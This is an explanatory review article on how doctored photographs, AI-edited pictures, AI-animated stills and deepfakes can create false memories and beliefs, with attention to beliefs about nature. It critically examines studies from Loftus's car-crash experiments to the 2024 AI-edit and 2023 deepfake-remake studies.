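# Synthetic imagery and false memories and beliefs about the natural world

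## What it means for a picture to plant a memory or a belief

Synthetic imagery is any picture or video that software has altered or made, from a retouched photograph to a fully generated clip. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how false information changes what people remember, and for more than twenty years some have used doctored photographs to do so. Most of their experiments concern crimes, accidents and childhood events. Generated footage of animals, storms and landscapes raises the question of whether such pictures can make people remember things they never saw or hold false beliefs about nature.

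Suppose someone scrolling on a phone sees a ten-second, software-generated clip in which a leopard walks into a suburban garden and lies down beside the family dog. Real leopards prey on dogs. A month later, when a friend mentions leopards, the viewer might say, "I saw a news report about one of those," or might say that leopards get on well with dogs. The first answer reflects a false memory of what the viewer saw, and the second reflects a false belief about leopards. An experiment designed to detect one of these errors can miss the other.

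### What the viewer can get wrong

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that differs from what the person experienced. The viewer has one if they remember the news report itself, with a reporter standing by the garden fence. A false belief is an untrue claim that a person accepts as fact, with or without a feeling of remembering it. If the viewer is sure that leopards are gentle with dogs and doesn't know where the idea came from, they have a false belief but no false memory.

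Source misattribution means remembering the content but assigning it to the wrong origin. Here the viewer recalls the lawn, the dog and the leopard quite accurately but thinks they came from a documentary. People make the same mistake with fiction. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) mentions a reader who later remembers a terrorist attack in a spy novel as real. Psychologists do not always distinguish source misattribution from false memory. Johnson and Mitchell, in *Source Monitoring*, list "false memories" among several names for source errors. The two do overlap, since a viewer who remembers the clip as news may well go on to remember a reporter who was never in it.

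The line between memory and belief is firmer. Nash, Wheeler and Hope (2015), in *On the persuadability of memory*, point out that remembering an event nearly always involves believing that it happened, while believing that it happened does not involve remembering it. A woman could become convinced that aliens once abducted her without recalling anything of the abduction. (The exceptions on the other side are nonbelieved memories, recollections that stay vivid after the person has accepted that the event never took place.)

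The choice of measure can change a result considerably. In 2015 Shaw and Porter reported that 70% of their participants had formed a false memory of committing a crime in adolescence after a series of suggestive interviews. Other researchers re-coded the same data with different criteria and classed most of these cases as false beliefs rather than false memories (43% of participants versus 26%), as Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) recount in *The history of an idea*, a review of fifty years of this research.

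For facts about nature, belief may matter more than memory. False beliefs can change behaviour. Nash and colleagues review experiments in which people who came to believe or remember that a certain food had made them ill in childhood later ate less of it, though they write that it is still an open question whether the memory or the belief caused the change.

### Events and facts

Psychologists divide long-term memory into two broad kinds. Episodic memory is memory for events, and it comes with a sense of re-experiencing them. Semantic memory is general knowledge of words, concepts and facts about the world, and it doesn't involve that sense.

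Most of what people know about nature is semantic. Nearly everyone knows that whales breathe air, but few can say who told them. Forgetting the source is normal and mostly harmless, because most sources were sound, but it also makes false claims easier to accept. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people expect the memory of an event to include some details of who, what, when and where. If something comes to mind without such details, they may take it for general knowledge. A viewer who remembers what a clip showed, but not the details of seeing it, can therefore mistake its content for general knowledge.

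*False memories in forensic psychology* (Pérez-Mata and Diges, 2024) describes a theory that people store both an exact record of an experience's surface details and a record of its general meaning, or gist. The exact record fades quickly, while the gist lasts. On this theory, someone who saw the leopard clip would remember that a leopard lay down next to a dog after forgetting the account name, the caption and any oddity in the way the paws moved, which are nearly all the details that could have shown that the clip was fake.

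Researchers who study memory distortion almost always focus on memories of events that people re-experience, and Nash and colleagues explicitly exclude semantic memory from their argument. So results about remembered events may not hold in the same form for facts about leopards.

### How people infer where a memory came from

The source-monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson and her colleagues set out in 1993, is the main account of how such errors arise. It starts from the claim that memories are not labelled with their origin, so people have to work it out.

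While the viewer watches the clip, the brain stores some of its colours, movement, sound and setting, along with the viewer's surprise and perhaps a passing thought about the neighbour's dog. It also has to bind these features together, and anything that disturbs the binding makes later errors more likely. Scrolling through a feed encourages divided attention, which disturbs binding, as Johnson and Mitchell note. It also encourages viewers to dwell on their own emotions instead of the details of the event, which has the same effect.

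A month later, the friend's remark reminds the viewer of some of the features, and the viewer infers from them where the memory came from, usually quickly and without deliberation. Memories of things people have seen tend to contain more colour and more detail of place and time than memories of things they have imagined, which contain more traces of the effort of imagining. People therefore tend to take a richly detailed mental image for something they saw. They use similar reasoning to tell one outside source from another. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a news story that people remember as sound without pictures, and so might attribute to radio rather than television.

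When the remembered details don't settle where a memory came from, people go by plausibility. Someone who half-remembers a political claim may credit it to a left-wing paper because it sounds like that paper, and *Source memory for advertisements* adds that people can do this even with no memory of reading the claim. Most people are used to seeing close footage of wild animals in documentaries or lighter news items, so they are likely to attribute remembered footage of a leopard to one of those. Such guesses work well when material comes from the kind of source its content suggests, but generated wildlife footage does not.

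People can also check a memory more slowly, against other things they know. Someone with a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party may recall that Frank was out of town that week, and reject the memory. But Johnson and Mitchell say that people make this effort mostly when a mistake would have serious consequences, and a wrong idea about leopards has no such consequences for most people.

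False memories contain less perceptual detail than true ones on average, which helps people reject things they only imagined. This quick check doesn't catch a realistic synthetic clip of a leopard, because the colour and movement in the memory come from watching the clip. The viewer's mistake is to assume that a camera filmed a real animal, and inspecting the memory can't show whether one did.

People also remember pictures well. Lionel Standing showed people each item for five seconds and tested them later. According to *Visual memory* (Woodman and Polyn, 2026), out of 1,000 items of each type, they remembered 615 words, 770 ordinary photographs and 880 photographs of vivid scenes, such as a dog smoking a pipe. A leopard lying beside a dog is surely closer to the last group. Standing tested whether people recognised the pictures, but not whether they knew where the pictures had come from.

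Belief can also help a memory form. In a model by Mazzoni and Kirsch that Nash and colleagues adopt, a person who firmly believes that an event happened lowers the standard for accepting a mental image of it as a memory. The person then needs only an image clear enough to meet that standard. Ordinarily they have to imagine one, but a clip provides it. The model concerns events in a person's own life, so it fits the news report that the viewer "remembers" watching better than it fits the belief about leopards and dogs.

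### The car-crash experiments

The misinformation effect occurs when false information that a person encounters after an event distorts their memory of it. Its best-known demonstration used a verb, rather than a picture, as the misinformation. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going when they "hit" each other, replacing "hit" with a different verb for some students. The average estimate rose from 31.8 mph for "contacted" to 34.0 for "hit", 38.1 for "bumped", 39.3 for "collided" and 40.8 for "smashed".

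The true speed made much less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and students estimated 37.7 mph for a 20 mph collision and 36.1 mph for one of the 40 mph collisions.

These estimates could differ without any change in memory, because the verb may sway a student who is hesitating between 30 and 40 mph. So Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film of a crash. Fifty were asked about speed with the word "smashed", fifty with the word "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed. Higher speed estimates did not explain the whole gap. Among students who had estimated between 6 and 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported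 glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer concluded that what people see and what they learn later can merge into one memory, after which they cannot tell which part came from which source.

The effect is real but modest. Two thirds of the "smashed" group answered correctly, and six students reported glass without any prompting. The verb result has had little support since. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a single attempt, a 2017 study that applied the design to sports collisions and found no effect of wording.

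The wider misinformation effect has better evidence. *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) tested 1,242 people using a sequence that later researchers adopted: an event, then misleading information, then a memory test. Participants saw slides of a car accident involving a pedestrian, and those who then received misleading information answered less accurately. In the usual version, the slides show a stop sign and the text describes a yield sign.

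In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), including Loftus, repeated one of the 1978 experiments online. They made the accident video in the game *Grand Theft Auto* and presented the misinformation as statements from other witnesses. Misled participants again chose the correct sign less often. To address the suspicion that people merely report what they think the experimenter wants, the team then offered four answers instead of two and had participants bet points on their confidence. The effect was smaller but remained, so the classic result is probably partly compliance and partly memory.

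Loftus's design applies directly to images of nature only if the person first saw the real event. Someone who watched a flood from a window and later sees a doctored photograph of the same street under deeper water is in much the same position as Loftus's participants. The person who watched the leopard clip is in a different position, because they had no memory of an earlier sighting for the clip to distort.

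### Edited photographs, generated images and animated stills

The leopard in the garden could have been faked in three ways. An editor could have pasted it into a real photograph of a lawn, by hand or with an AI tool. A generator could have produced the whole scene, garden and leopard, from a written description. Or software could have started from a real photograph of a leopard and generated video of the seconds that follow, in which case the animal is real but its behaviour is not. A deepfake is a video that AI made or altered so that it appears to show a real or plausible event that never occurred, whether it began with a photograph or a written description.

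Viewers can check different things depending on how the image was made. An edited photograph has an original somewhere, and a person who knows the street may notice what is new. An animated still is harder to fault on appearance, since the markings and proportions come from a living leopard, but the animation adds behaviour, which is what people look to wildlife films to learn about. A wholly generated image has no original to find.

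In much of the research on technology and memory that Loftus and colleagues review, experimenters altered something real, such as a childhood photograph, footage of a card game, or a film star's face. This research is more directly relevant to edits and animated stills than to scenes generated from scratch.

### Why nature is a special case

Few people have watched a wild leopard, and fewer have watched one meet a dog. Most other species are also rarely seen in person, as are places such as the deep sea or the inside of a hurricane. People know them largely from pictures, so several of the checks that operate in the memory experiments are missing.

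A witness to a crash can compare a false report with their memory of the crash. Loftus and colleagues link the greater power of late misinformation to the difficulty of noticing a mismatch once that memory has weakened. In the leopard example, there is no original memory to compare with the picture. People also have a safeguard against false beliefs about their childhood. In Mazzoni and Kirsch's model, the thought "I would remember that if it had happened" can stop such a belief from forming. People don't expect to remember a fact about leopards in that way, so having no memory of it doesn't make them doubt it.

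People also see real and generated animals on the same screen, sometimes within a minute of each other, and they confuse sources more when the sources are more alike. This can happen even if they have forgotten nothing. *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment*, which deals with credible and noncredible websites, cites work in which children recalled details from three out of four similar events but often attributed them to the wrong event.

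Prior knowledge still gives some protection. Pérez-Mata and Diges explain that people tend to reject a suggestion that is blatantly wrong or that they cannot fit to anything they know. A herder who has lost dogs to leopards would dismiss the clip at once, but a viewer in a city without leopards has only other pictures to compare it with. That viewer can at least look the matter up, whereas nobody can look up whether they took a balloon ride as a child. Even after a clear correction, though, false information can continue to shape judgements (the continued-influence effect).

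## Experiments with photographs and videos doctored by hand

The balloon ride comes from an experiment that Kimberley Wade and three colleagues published in 2002, the first to test whether a doctored photograph could make people remember an event that never happened. Until then, researchers had planted false childhood memories by telling participants invented stories and attributing them to the participants' families. In the best known of these studies, from 1995, about a quarter of the 24 participants came to remember being lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five.

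### The balloon ride

The 20 participants were students aged 18 to 28. Each had a relative who secretly helped the researchers by supplying photographs from the participant's childhood and confirming that he or she had never been up in a balloon. The researchers then cut the child and at least one other family member out of the family photographs and pasted them into the basket of a hot-air balloon.

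In three interviews over one to two weeks, participants looked at the fake photograph and three real ones and tried to remember each event. If they remembered nothing, the interviewer told them this was common. She then asked them to close their eyes and imagine being back in the balloon, thinking about who was with them, what the weather was like and what they could see over the side. Participants also took the pictures home and spent a few minutes each night trying to remember the ride.

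Nobody remembered the ride on first seeing the photograph. By the end of the first interview seven people remembered it at least in part, and by the third interview ten did. The researchers classed four of these memories as clear and six as partial. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025) recount in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* that the reports began as fragments and grew to include feelings and surroundings that the photograph did not show. One participant at first denied any such ride but eventually placed it at a local school on a Saturday, with their mother on the ground taking the picture. Even so, people with clear false memories were on average 67% confident that the ride had happened, compared with 91% for the real events they recalled.

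The study had no comparison group. Everyone saw the fake photograph and went through the interviews, so the 50% reflects the whole procedure, not the photograph alone. With only 20 people, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 30% and 70%. In 2023 a Norwegian team repeated the experiment with a ride on a Viking ship, again with 20 students. Drouin and colleagues report that eight of them (40%) came to remember the ride.

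### A photograph against 45 words

In 2005 Maryanne Garry and Wade compared the fake photograph with a 45-word description of the same balloon ride in a study of 44 young adults. According to the systematic review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016), 82% of those who read the description reported at least some image or memory of the ride, compared with 50% of those who saw the photograph. When only memories counted, the figures were about 41% and 29%.

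Garry and Wade's explanation was that a description leaves people free to fill in the scene from their own lives, whereas a photograph already shows them what the balloon looked like and who was in it.

In a follow-up, *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues showed 53 people both the description and the photograph, several days apart. Some saw the description first and others the photograph. Those who read the description first reported more false images and memories, and judges rated them as more convinced that the ride had happened (4.1 against 3.4 on a five-point scale). Nobody in either group reported any false details until the interviewer had led them through the imagining exercise.

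Pooled data weakly support the same conclusion. In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) found false memories in 25.9% of people who had seen a photograph of the suggested event and 33.6% of people who had not. But every photograph showed a balloon ride, and the studies differed in other ways, so something other than the photographs may explain the gap.

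Participants in the balloon study saw the balloon from outside and had to imagine being in it, whereas the leopard clip shows the whole scene. These results therefore do not mean that a fake wildlife clip is weaker than a caption.

### A genuine photograph beside a false story

An undoctored photograph can help plant a false memory. Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues (2004), in *True Photographs and False Memories*, asked 45 students to remember three events from their school days. Two were real. In the third, which their parents said had never happened, the student and a friend had hidden Slime, a brightly coloured toy gel, in their teacher's desk and had to sit facing a wall as punishment.

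The researchers gave 23 of the students, chosen at random, their class photograph from each year, which showed the children in the class but not the prank. Everyone did imagining exercises and took the written story home for a week, and the photograph group took the picture home too. Judges who did not know which students had received photographs read the transcripts and decided that 65% of the photograph group remembered the prank, compared with 23% of the others.

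Because students were randomly assigned to receive a photograph, this study is better evidence than the balloon study that the picture itself made a difference. The two groups also said they had tried to remember about equally often, an average of six times during the week. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the photograph made the story more credible and helped students speculate about details, such as which classmate might have been the accomplice.

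When the researchers revealed that one of the three events was false, all but three students correctly identified it. They could have worked this out from the attention the event had received, but many were still astonished. One said, "No way! I remember it! That is so weird!"

The closest equivalent for nature to the class photographs is a real photograph of a leopard with a false caption. But those photographs showed people the students had known and accompanied a story about the students themselves.

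### Protests and politicians

Memories of news events are a closer parallel to beliefs about nature than childhood memories are, because most people know both news and nature through the media. In 2007 Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus showed 299 people in Italy either original or doctored photographs of two protests. One photograph showed the man who stood in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the doctored version added crowds of onlookers. The other showed a peaceful march in Rome in 2003 against the Iraq war, and the doctored version added riot police and a masked demonstrator. People who saw the doctored Rome photograph said they remembered the march as more violent, with more damage to property, and were less inclined to join a future protest. The comparison with the original photographs shows that the alteration changed people's answers, but not necessarily their memories,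 because they may have answered from the picture they had just seen.

Frenda and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2013, with 5,269 readers of the online magazine *Slate*. Each person answered questions about four political events, each shown with a photograph. Three of the events were real and one was invented, such as Barack Obama shaking hands with the president of Iran. About half said they remembered the false event happening, and 27% said they had seen it on the news. Conservatives were more likely to accept the Obama handshake, and liberals were more likely to accept a story that George W. Bush had been on holiday with a baseball star during Hurricane Katrina.

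That 27% looks like large-scale source misattribution, but people make the same mistake without a picture. In *Crashing Memory 2.0*, Patihis and Loftus asked adults about footage of the plane that crashed in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001. No such footage exists, yet 33% indicated in a questionnaire that they remembered it and gave at least one false detail. In a more thorough face-to-face interview, only 13% described a detailed false memory. Every false event in the *Slate* study came with a photograph, so the study cannot show how many readers would have "remembered" those events from the question alone.

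In 2018 Robert Nash tested whether a fake photograph has to be convincing to affect people's beliefs, using pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London and the 2011 royal wedding. Some participants saw a genuine photograph, others saw one doctored to include protesters and unrest, and a third group saw a doctored one that was obviously fake, because it carried a written disclaimer or was deliberately edited badly. The convincing fakes had small effects on some of the participants' beliefs about the event, and the obvious fakes had effects of about the same size. If this holds more widely, visible flaws in a fake picture of a flood or a wildfire may protect viewers less than one would expect.

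### Videos of people's own actions

In the childhood studies, researchers had to rely on parents' word that an event had never happened. Nash, Wade and D. Stephen Lindsay avoided this problem by creating events in the laboratory and doctoring the recordings. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) used the same method.

Twenty people each sat across a table from a researcher and copied 26 simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing the table, while a camera filmed them both. After each participant left, the researcher sat down again and filmed himself performing two more actions. The team combined this footage with earlier footage of the participant watching. Since participants had copied every action they watched, the composite implied that they had performed these two as well.

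Two days later, participants watched a three-minute video that mixed the two fake clips with ten real ones. They then rated, from 1 to 8, how strongly they remembered performing various actions and how strongly they believed they had done so. About four hours later, the researchers told them which clips were fake and asked for new ratings.

| Average rating (1 to 8) | Belief before | Belief after | Memory before | Memory after |
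|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions performed | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Actions in fake clips | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Actions neither performed nor shown | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

The fake clips raised belief and memory ratings far above the level for actions that participants had neither performed nor seen in the video. The correction then brought belief ratings back down to that level. Memory ratings also fell, but stayed significantly above it. Memory ratings exceeded belief ratings for 42.5% of the fake actions after the correction, up from 15% before it.

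These are nonbelieved memories, though mostly faint ones. The average of 3.73 is in the lower half of the scale, and some of the mismatches are probably noise, since they also occurred for 17.5% of the actions that participants had neither performed nor seen in the video. Stronger cases occur outside the laboratory. The psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered someone trying to kidnap him when he was a small child, even after he learned that his nanny had made the story up. In a survey of 1,593 students that Clark and colleagues cite, nearly a quarter reported remembering something they no longer believed had happened.

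A viewer who learns that the leopard in a nature clip was fake still accurately remembers watching the footage. The correction has to change only what they believe about leopards.

### How researchers score a false memory

Clark's participants rated themselves, but in the childhood studies judges usually read interview transcripts and sort them into categories, which differ between teams. In the balloon study, participants had a clear memory if they reported remembering the ride and added consistent details that the photograph did not show. Those who added such details without claiming to remember the ride counted as having a partial memory. The Slime study had a category for people who described images of the event but did not seem to experience them as memories.

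Brewin and Andrews argue that a full memory should include both an experience of recollecting the event and confidence that the recollection is real. They collected 22 data sets from studies that tried to plant a childhood memory with a false story, a doctored photograph or both, and sorted the results by how demanding the definition of a memory was.

| Study | Any image, speculation or memory | Images alone excluded | Full memory |
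|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon ride, doctored photograph (2002) | 50% | | 20% |
| Balloon ride, doctored photograph (2005) | 50% | 29% | |
| Balloon ride, description (2005) | 82% | 41% | |
| Slime story alone | 46% | 23% | |
| Slime story with class photograph | 78% | 65% | |
| Weighted average of all studies with that measure | 47% | 25% | 15% |

The averages in the bottom row come from different groups of studies. Only eight of the 22 datasets have a figure for full memories, and the Slime experiment, which had very high rates, is not one of them. This explains part of the fall from 47% to 15%. But the rate also drops within single studies, often by half or more, as in the original balloon experiment.

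The measured rate of false memories also depends on who judges them. In one balloon study with 89 students, the investigators decided that 36% had a false memory, but only 20% of the students said so themselves. People asked to imagine an event in detail will describe it in detail, and someone reading the transcript may not be able to tell memory from imagination.

Brewin and Andrews doubt that even the 15% are all full memories. They cite a published example of a "clear" false memory of spilling a punch bowl at a wedding. The participant described bumping a table so that some glasses tipped over, hedged nearly every statement with "I think", and doubted there had been a pitcher. That could be a real memory of a different accident. They conclude that most people resist such suggestions, and that claims about how easy it is to plant a childhood memory go beyond the data.

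### The argument over the rate

Several researchers who had run the original experiments disagreed. Scoboria and colleagues, including Wade and Lindsay, objected to averaging results that different teams had scored by different rules. They obtained 423 transcripts from eight of the studies and had new judges score them all by the same rules. To count as a false memory, a report had to show at least moderate acceptance of the event, some mental imagery and some detail beyond the suggestion, and the participant must not have denied remembering the event.

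By this standard, 30.4% of participants had a false memory. Another 23% accepted the event to some degree without remembering it. About 10% gave reports that looked like vivid memories to the judges but said they did not remember the event, which supports Brewin and Andrews's point that transcripts can mislead.

The gap between the two sides is smaller than the gap between their headline figures. Without the memories that Scoboria and colleagues classed as partial, their rate falls to about 22%, compared with Brewin and Andrews's 15%. Scoboria and colleagues mainly objected that a single average hides how much the rate depends on the method. The rate was 46% when the suggestion included personal details, the interviewer used imagining exercises and no photograph showed the event. It was 26% in the remaining conditions.

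The argument revived after Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the shopping-mall study with 123 people in 2023. Trained coders judged that 35% had a full or partial false memory. Only 14% of participants said they remembered being lost, although another 52% believed it had happened. Andrews and Brewin then searched the transcripts for six core details of the planted story, such as crying and being helped by an elderly woman. People classed as having a false memory recalled an average of 1.5 of the six, and about half described some other occasion that may have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. Drouin and colleagues say the rate could be as low as 4% on the strictest reading.

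Wade, Loftus and others replied that true memories also contain errors and borrowed details, so a fragment of real experience does not make a planted memory true. Murphy and a colleague criticised the choice of details. One of the six was the child's age, which nobody with a full false memory had mentioned, but it was weighted the same as being lost at all. They also argued that there is no single rate of false memory.

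That last point seems right, and it makes the 4% and the 35% less contradictory than they look. The 4% are people who reproduced much of a particular story and had no similar experience to draw on, while the 35% are people who seemed to remember at least some part of being lost. For false beliefs about nature, the more relevant figure is the two thirds of participants who either remembered being lost or believed they had been.

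However, belief is not always strong in these studies. Brewin and Andrews found that average belief ratings mostly fell in the lower half of the scale. In the two samples for which Scoboria and colleagues had ratings, the average was 4.7 out of 8, but ratings varied widely, and 28% of people chose the highest rating.

### Trusted interviewers and facts about nature

The balloon study shows that a doctored photograph, with the right encouragement, can start a false memory without a false story from a relative. None of the childhood studies can show how often this happens without that encouragement, because the interviewers presented the false event as something the family had vouched for, treated forgetting as normal and asked people to keep trying. In Brewin and Andrews's review, 46% of participants reported some image or memory in studies that used imagining exercises, compared with 27%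 in those that did not.

The doctored-video experiment produced strong false beliefs without such exercises. But participants knew that the researchers had filmed them, so they had an excellent reason to trust the recording. People have less reason to trust a clip from an unknown account, though they may see it many more times than any participant saw the balloon image.

Suggestions that included photographs of familiar people or a teacher's real name produced more false recollections, probably because these details brought back real memories that participants could build on. Pictures of wildlife, such as a generated image of a leopard in a stranger's garden, lack this connection to the viewer's life.

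Another result suggests that false beliefs about nature may be easier to plant. When researchers told people that they had taken the balloon ride at the age of two, 38% reported some image or memory of it, compared with 19% of those told that they had been ten. People do not expect to remember being two, so the lack of a memory gives them little reason to doubt the claim, as it would with a claim about leopards. But these participants were still judging whether something had happened to them, and none of the experiments asked people what an animal does, where it lives or whether a natural event could occur.

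## Experiments with AI-edited pictures and AI-made video

For the balloon experiment, researchers had to cut and paste a separate photograph for every participant. Anyone can now make such changes in a few steps on a phone, and some cameras remove unwanted details automatically. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pictures altered by AI change what people remember of the originals. Elizabeth Loftus was on the team, and the experiment follows the sequence of her 1978 study, with altered pictures in place of misleading text.

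### Twenty-four pictures and a game of Pac-Man

The 200 participants lived in the United States and were aged 20 to 73. They all looked at the same 24 pictures, which included politicians shaking hands, views from a trip and a portrait of an astronaut. They had two minutes for the set, or about five seconds a picture, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes.

Participants then saw a second set of 24 images or videos, which differed between four randomly assigned groups of about 50 people. The control group saw the original pictures again. Another group saw the same pictures after the researchers had altered 12 of them with Adobe Photoshop's AI tools, for example by adding a military vehicle, changing a woman's expression or removing signs of melting ice. The other two groups saw five-second videos, which the researchers made with Dream Machine, a program that animates still images. One group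 saw videos of the original pictures and the other saw videos of the edited set.

Participants then answered one question about each original picture, such as whether they remembered seeing the bride smiling. The screen showed the picture with the relevant part masked. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory.

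| Second set | Wrong answers, all 12 edited pictures | Edits to people | Edits to objects | Edits to environment | Confidence in wrong answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 18.9% | 19.0% | 15.6% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| Videos of original images | 23.7% | 24.0% | 18.7% | 16.0% | 4.4 |
| Edited images | 31.4% | 41.8% | 20.9% | 24.8% | 5.0 |
| Videos of edited images | 38.7% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 5.4 |

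People who saw videos of edited pictures were the worst affected. They got an average of 4.6 of the 12 questions wrong, about twice the control group's 2.3. Nobody had misled the control group, so about half of the video group's errors would probably have happened anyway. The groups did about equally well on the 12 pictures the researchers left unedited, so it is unlikely that one group had worse memories or took less care.

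Both groups that saw edited material made significantly more errors than the control group. It is less clear whether videos of edited stills had a stronger effect than the stills themselves. Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not list the difference in errors between these two groups as significant, although the video group gave fewer correct answers (44% against 54%).

The videos of original pictures had no significant effect, but the questions covered only the details that the edits had changed. They didn't test whether participants remembered movements that the software had added, so the result doesn't rule out false memories from animated stills.

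The confidence result is weaker than the result for errors. People who saw videos of edited pictures were more confident in their wrong answers than the control group, but by less than one point on the seven-point scale. The p-value for differences between the groups was 0.035, which would not have met the threshold of about 0.007 that the researchers used for two of their other main results, apparently to allow for the number of tests.

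### Melting ice

The edits to the environment come closest to false pictures of nature. They included removing the ice melt, changing the time of day and changing a background. The rate of wrong answers about these pictures was 9.5% in the control group and 33.3% among people who saw videos of the edited versions.

That is an increase of 3.5 times, but the text of the 2024 preprint gives 2.2 times, which does not match the averages printed beside it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) presented the published version at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Its abstract repeats the overall ratios of 2.05 for false memories and 1.19 for confidence, but gives no ratio for the environment.

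On either figure, the researchers' conclusion that people are especially easy to mislead about surroundings looks doubtful. By the printed averages, errors about the environment rose by the largest proportion, compared with 2.4 times for people and 2.3 times for objects. In percentage points, however, they rose by 24, compared with 26 for people and 21 for objects. The ratio for the environment is high mainly because the control group made so few mistakes about it.

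The numbers are also small. With three pictures of each type, the percentages correspond to 14 wrong answers out of 147 in the control group and 50 out of 150 in the group that saw videos of edited pictures. The researchers describe this breakdown as exploratory and did not test it for significance. Only one of the three environment edits concerned a natural process, melting ice, and the researchers give no separate figure for it.

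Someone who misremembered one photograph might still be quite sure that the world's ice is melting. The researchers illustrate their concern with a student who watches an accurate NASA video about climate change in class, later comes across an AI-generated video that shows no sign of it, and changes their mind about the issue. The experiment tested whether people's memories of what they had seen changed, but did not measure their beliefs.

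### Whether a wrong answer was a false memory

Some of the wrong answers were probably not false memories in the ordinary sense. When an edit had removed something, the wrong answer was to deny having seen it. Someone who pictured unmelted ice would give that answer, but so would someone who had looked at the photograph for five seconds and not noticed any meltwater.

A control group would normally account for this kind of forgetting, but this one saw the correct details twice. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect the benefit of a second look at the originals rather than harm from the edits. A group that saw no second version of the 12 pictures would have separated these two effects. Wiechert and colleagues included a similar group when they repeated Loftus's traffic-sign experiment, in which some participants read witness statements that did not mention the sign.

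Participants may also have lost track of which set of images a question was about. The introduction told them that they would see images, then "filtered" versions, and then give "feedback" on the filter, which could have led them to expect questions about the filtered set. The bride question specified "the original picture", but another example question in the paper has only "the picture".

Even participants who understood the question could have reached a wrong answer by reasoning. Filters usually change colours and lighting, so they could sensibly have assumed that a soldier in the filtered version had been in the original too. This inference would produce the same questionnaire answer as a source misattribution, and Pataranutaporn's team had no check comparable to the betting that Wiechert and colleagues used.

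The whole procedure took place in one sitting, and it's hard to say which way this biases the result. People's memories of the originals were still fresh, which should have helped them notice the changes, but they had seen the edited versions more recently. After a month, both memories would have faded, and people might mix them up more often or remember neither.

The pictures had no personal importance to the participants. That would be a serious weakness in a study of family photographs, but it matters less here because most pictures of nature are not personally important to the people who see them.

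A more serious difference from ordinary life is that participants saw the true picture first, whereas people who see a fake wildlife clip may see the real thing only later, if at all. In another experiment, Wiechert and colleagues gave people the misleading information before the film of the crash instead of after it, and the misinformation effect disappeared. They warn that the reversed order may itself explain the result. Still, the result gives some reason to hope that someone who watches a fake clip of a calving glacier and then a genuine one will remember the genuine one correctly.

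### A label that everyone saw

The second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image". The edits still led to more errors, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that a passive notice may not be enough to protect memory. They suggest labels that prompt people to consider whether a picture is accurate.

Their experiment cannot show whether the label helped, because all four groups saw it, including the control group, whose pictures were unedited. Measuring its effect would have required another group that saw the edited pictures without the label. The label is also vague, since "enhanced" suggests sharper detail or brighter colours. A viewer would be unlikely to guess from it that someone had removed the meltwater from a landscape.

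The researchers also found no group of people who were unaffected by the edits. People who distrusted official information and the media made about as many errors as people who trusted them, and education, self-rated memory and familiarity with AI filters made no significant difference either. Older people had slightly fewer false memories, on average about one fewer for a 60-year-old than for a 30-year-old. With only 200 participants, the study could easily have missed other differences of that size.

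### Film remakes that nobody made

Experiments with doctored footage of people's own actions came years before the study by Pataranutaporn's team, and psychologists at University College Cork had already tested deepfakes. The team nevertheless wrote that they believed theirs was the first study of how manipulated video affects false memory.

In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) used deepfakes that film fans had posted online, in which one actor's face replaces another's. In an online survey, supposedly about recent remakes, 436 people each considered six films. Four were real remakes, such as *Total Recall* and *Carrie*. The other two came from four made-up remakes: *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, *The Matrix* with Will Smith, *Indiana Jones* with Chris Pratt, and *Captain Marvel* with Charlize Theron. Every film had a short written description, and three of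 the six also had a clip.

On average, 49% of people "remembered" the invented films. The clips made no significant difference to any of them.

| Invented remake | Description and deepfake clip | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |

Of those who remembered the *Captain Marvel* remake, 41% said it was better than the original. Confusion with the real *Captain Marvel*, released in 2019, may partly explain the remake's high figures.

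Murphy and colleagues counted people as remembering a film if they said they had seen it, had seen clips or trailers, or had only heard of it. A participant who had just watched the clip in the survey could therefore truthfully say they had seen a clip. Of those who read only a description of the real remake of *Total Recall*, 43% said they remembered it, about the same as for most of the invented films. Many of the yes answers probably meant only that the title and cast sounded familiar.

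The researchers then told participants that some of the films might be fake, and asked them to rate how likely each was to be real, from 0 to 100. Real films averaged 66 and invented ones 30, so a general warning was enough to make most people doubt the invented films. Seeing a clip raised the rating of real films from 62 to 71, but left that of invented films at about 30.

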